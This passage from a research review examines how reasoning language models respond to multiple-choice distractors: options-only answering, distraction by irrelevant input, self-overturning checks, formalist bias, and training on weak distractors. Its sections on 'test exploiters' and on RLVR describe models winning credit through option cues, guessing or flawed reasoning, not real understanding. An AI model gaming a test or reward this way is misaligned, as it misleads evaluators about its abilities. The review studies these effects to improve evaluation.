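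The written reasoning also makes options-only success look more reasonable. Balepur and colleagues classified the strategies in 180 examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. In some, the model picked an option for a trivial reason, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number on the list. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then chose the correct answer on ARC, its guess matched the real question 83 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it chose a wrong answer. Trivial cues were more common in failures than in successes.

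One item asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle because the others had to do with heating or preserving things. This error came from picking the odd one out, not from semantic fit.

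### When the chosen letter misstates the mistake

A model's wrong choices are harder to interpret if it uses the options to reach its answer. According to the ICML summary of *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of its mistake. The summary gives no figure for how often, but the preprint's data show two ways this could happen.

A model may calculate an answer, fail to find it on the list and choose the nearest option. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that models got right with options and wrong without them. Reasoning models picked the option nearest to their wrong answer in about 23 per cent of these cases, and Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, did so in 86 per cent. The nearest option was correct in these cases, but on other questions it could just as well be wrong.

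The problem ⅓ ÷ ½ might have the options ⅔, ⅙, ⅚ and 1. A model would get ⅙ if it didn't invert the divisor, and ⅚ if it added the fractions. But a model that made an arithmetic slip and got 0.8 might also pick ⅚, because it is about 0.83 and so the closest option. A tester who relied on the error assigned to each option would then wrongly conclude that the model had added the fractions.

A model can also know the answer and still pick the wrong letter. When the options came late, some models gave the right answer in their own words and then chose a distractor. The reported rate was 4 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-70B, but 56 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, another reasoning model, and 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. The two higher rates suggest trouble with the format or with the program that extracts answers, since they can be explained without any misconception about the subject.

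Error shares still accurately describe which options a model picked, but to say why, a tester should get the model's free answer before showing it the options. If the model's free answer to the fraction problem is ⅙ and it then chooses ⅙, the label probably fits, but if its free answer is 0.8 and it then chooses ⅙, the label doesn't fit.

Asking a question more than once also reveals more of the wrong options a model will choose. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested several newer models on eight presentations of each question. One model, Jev 1.14, missed 840 questions on the original presentation and 1,079 at least once across all eight. On those 1,079 questions, it chose 1,676 different wrong options, or about 1.6 per question. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chose more than one wrong option on 451 questions, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so on 663.

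If one plausible wrong option caused all of a model's errors on a question, the model would choose that option every time it got the question wrong. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 usually gave the same answer again, but the prompt also stayed the same. These counts don't show whether writing out reasoning makes a model more or less likely to repeat the same wrong option.

### Reasoning that builds on a tempting cue

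Reasoning can help a model notice that an option doesn't fit the facts, but it can also lead the model to construct an argument for that option. In one CenterBench trace, for example, Gemini justified a wrong verb by saying that it made sense. Two larger studies tested how reasoning models handle misleading material, but both put the distractors in the input, as extra text or additions to a picture, rather than among the answer options. They can therefore show that a model gets distracted, but not which wrong option misleads it.

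In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on problems from 11 datasets. They added to each problem a random document, a random chat history, or a text that resembled the problem but didn't help to solve it. Every model's average score fell most with the similar text, by 30 to 81 per cent of the original score.

The 81 per cent fall was in the score of an 8-billion-parameter model. It is that steep largely because the researchers used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down, and this model scored 0.8 per cent on one test of tool use. With an ordinary average, its score falls by 45 per cent, from 48.5 to 26.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls by 29 per cent, compared with 38 per cent under the harmonic mean.

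On GPQA Diamond, the four-option science test, similar text was often no worse than random text:

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% | 71.3% | 72.3% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.6% | 76.5% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2% | 75.3% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 71.0% | 51.6% | 64.3% | 60.3% |
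| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 66.7% | 39.9% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 30.0% | 17.4% | 17.3% | 27.4% |

On this test, similar text did the most harm to only three of the seven models, and for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the difference was a fraction of a point. The large effects appeared on other tests. On MuSiQue, which requires a model to combine facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.3 to 37.4 per cent with similar text but only to 85.0 with a random document. Similarity seems to matter most when a model has to find its evidence in the text, as in reading questions like the one about the nurse.

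Lee and colleagues report that with distracting text, accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer. Hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, so this alone doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It describes tasks on which extending the reasoning lowers accuracy, including simple counting problems with distractors in the question.

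All seven models in *Lost in the Noise* were reasoning models, so its results don't show whether ordinary models would have done better. Sun, Zhan and colleagues made that comparison in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (June 2026). They added true but irrelevant details to 506 images without changing the correct answers, and people checked every edited image.

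Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points of accuracy, while five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points and its thinking version 4.0. When the researchers blurred the images or degraded them in other ways, the base models and their reasoning versions lost about equally, so the extra loss was specific to meaningful distractions. The difference between the two Qwen3 versions comes to only about 14 images, but all six comparisons point the same way. (Five of them share a base model, so they aren't fully independent.)

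The wrong answers also mentioned the added detail more often than the right ones. GPT-5 mentioned it in 53 per cent of its wrong answers and 9 per cent of its right ones. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the detail entered the reasoning and caused the errors. That is plausible, but a model that is already stuck may also start describing whatever else is in the picture. And Vision-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned the details no more often than its base model but lost almost twice as many points.

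GPT-5 lost 3.6 points, while the older GPT-4o lost 7.5, so a good reasoning model can be less distractible than an ordinary one. This is consistent with the paired results, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning.

### Talking itself out of the right answer

Re-checking an answer can also do harm. *ELAIPBENCH* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has 403 questions about AI research papers, with distractors that are partly true or that the paper doesn't support. Most of the questions have two or three correct options, and a model gets credit only if it selects exactly the right set.

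| Model | One correct option (88 questions) | Several correct options (315) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.8% | 40.6% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 46.6% | 34.6% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.0% | 41.9% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.8% | 24.1% | 25.8% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning often lowers accuracy, but the losses came from questions with several correct options. On ordinary questions with one correct option, reasoning raised GPT-5's score by almost 15 points and made little difference for DeepSeek.

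Researchers read the reasoning behind 30 wrong answers. In more than half, the model had found the correct answer and then overturned it while checking. In one case, QwQ-32B had to say which of four quantities in a paper were hyperparameters, which are settings chosen by researchers rather than learned by a model. It correctly included a threshold that the paper's authors had set to 10 per cent. Then it reconsidered, decided that a fixed value didn't count because nobody had tuned it, and left it out.

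That error made the answer incomplete, but the model did not choose a distractor. The error wouldn't happen in the same form on a question with one correct option. With only 30 cases, the share of about half also has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way. Most importantly, the researchers read only wrong answers, so they can't tell how often checking turned a wrong first answer into a right one. The 30 cases therefore don't show that checking does more harm than good.

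Two features of the test make the low scores harder to interpret. First, the researchers limited the reasoning models to 4,096 tokens, and a model that reaches the limit may never give its answer. QwQ-32B wrote the longest reasoning and had the lowest score, 9.7 per cent. Second, Dai and colleagues class 209 questions as hard because a human expert got them wrong. No model answered more than two of these correctly, though random guessing would get at least 20 right. Some answer keys may be wrong, or the distractors may be extremely effective. A second person checked each key against the evidence, but used excerpts that the question's writer had chosen.

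### Formal answers to everyday questions

Reasoning models can also go wrong by ignoring what is plausible. In October 2026, Ozeki and colleagues, whose test includes the argument about 2 + 2 and the blue car, compared four reasoning models with three ordinary ones. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" when asked whether a conclusion followed.

Textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree on six of the ten types of argument. Some are formally valid but sound wrong, such as the step from a duty to be honest to a duty to be honest or lie. Others sound fine but aren't valid in standard logic, such as "You may have cake or fruit, therefore you may have cake." The researchers measure which side a model takes with

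$$\text{formalist bias} = \frac{\text{formal answers} - \text{everyday answers}}{\text{items on which the two disagree}}$$

The test has 120 such items. A model that gave the formal answer to 84, the everyday answer to 30 and "undetermined" to 6 would have a bias of (84 − 30)/120, or 0.45.

The reasoning models were right almost every time when logic and everyday judgement agreed. When the two conflicted, ordinary models told to reason step by step often came closer to everyday judgement than the reasoning models did, sometimes even when both shared a base model. For example, an ordinary Qwen3 model did not infer a duty to recycle or burn plastic from a duty to recycle it, although logic allows that inference.

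Most models of both kinds reached a bias close to 1 when told to use strict logic, but none went much below −0.65 when told to use common sense.

Reasoning training seems to make these models favour formal rules over what sounds natural. That would protect a model from plausible distractors when the answer key follows formal logic, but cause errors when it follows ordinary usage. However, Ozeki and colleagues took the everyday answers from the literature on logic and linguistics and did not survey people to confirm them. Readers could well disagree about an argument like "It might be raining, therefore it might not be raining", and each of the seven models gave the everyday answer less than half the time on arguments of that type.

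### How distractors shape the training

Some of these habits may come from the training questions. Developers often train reasoning models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards it if the answer matches the key. With multiple-choice questions, a model can earn the reward by guessing or by ruling out obviously wrong options, and the training then reinforces any poor reasoning that preceded the correct answer.

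Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, describe the chance of a reward after flawed reasoning as a mixture of preference and guessing:

$$P(\text{key} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here n is the number of options, λ is how much of the choice is pure guessing, and s is how strongly the model prefers the key to the distractors despite its bad reasoning. Weak distractors make s high. With invented values of λ = 0.4, n = 4 and s = 0.7, the chance of choosing the key is 52 per cent. Adding six equally weak options lowers it only to 46 per cent, whereas keeping four options but using better distractors, so that s falls to 0.2, lowers it to 22 per cent.

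To test how distractor strength affects training, the researchers cut MMLU-Pro questions down to the correct answer and one distractor. They measured each distractor's strength by its error share. Then they trained two small models on versions with the weakest, a random or the strongest distractor, and tested them on ten-option questions.

| Distractor used in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2-7B |
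|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Training on weak distractors lowered scores by 3 and 7 points compared with training on random ones. Strong distractors raised scores by less than a point, which could easily be noise. The models trained on weak distractors also wrote shorter reasoning, apparently because they had learned to answer without much of it, and soon got many of the training questions right on every attempt.

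Guo and colleagues then built a procedure that replaces weak distractors one at a time. A language model writes a new wrong option, which stays only if it attracts more of the trained model's errors than the one it replaces. After seven rounds on medical questions, right answers reached through flawed reasoning fell from 26 to 11 per cent in a sample of 200 responses. Compared with training on the original questions, training on the revised ones raised average accuracy on five medical tests by 1.7 points for Qwen2-7B and 2.5 points for Llama. The researchers highlight gains of just over 3 points, but these are measured against the models before any of this training.

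This procedure searches for options that mislead the model, so it carries the same risk as adversarial filtering. In a check of 5,000 questions, it gave 222 of them at least one "wrong" option that meant the same as the correct answer, such as "Vitamin B1" for thiamine. An automatic check caught these, but it could miss an acceptable answer that isn't a synonym, and training would then penalize the model for choosing it.

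The study shows that weak distractors made training less effective for two small models. It doesn't show that large reasoning models learned to use the options through such training. Some developers avoid the risk by turning multiple-choice questions into open ones. The researchers also didn't measure whether training on strong distractors changed which wrong options the models chose.

### Which models the evidence covers

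These studies tested models of different ages and compared different things, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | Newest or strongest reasoning models | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* | o3, Qwen3-32B | reasoning and ordinary models, with options early, late or absent |
| Balepur and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | the same model with and without reasoning |
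| Lee and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, gpt-oss-120b | clean and distracting input |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5, Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | base models and their reasoning versions |
| Dai and colleagues | GPT-5 thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | direct answers and reasoning |
| Ozeki and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, Olmo 3.1 32B Think | reasoning and ordinary models |
| Guo and colleagues | none (trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B) | weak and strong distractors in training |

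The findings conflict most on whether reasoning helps at all. Reasoning raised accuracy in most of the comparisons by Balepur and colleagues and lowered it in most of those by Dai and colleagues, although both tested GPT-5. The output limit and the questions with several correct options probably explain much of this difference, since reasoning clearly helped GPT-5 on the *ELAIPBENCH* questions with only one correct option. Long papers full of half-true statements may also be harder than short exam questions, which would fit the results on distracting input.

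None of the studies in the table tested a frontier model from late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from tests with other aims. Claude Sonnet 5 still chose some wrong options after Kim and Jung removed the correct answers, and GPT-5.6 answered many of Ovcharov's law questions without the stems. Neither result shows what share of the models' errors were plausible wrong options, or whether reasoning changes that share.
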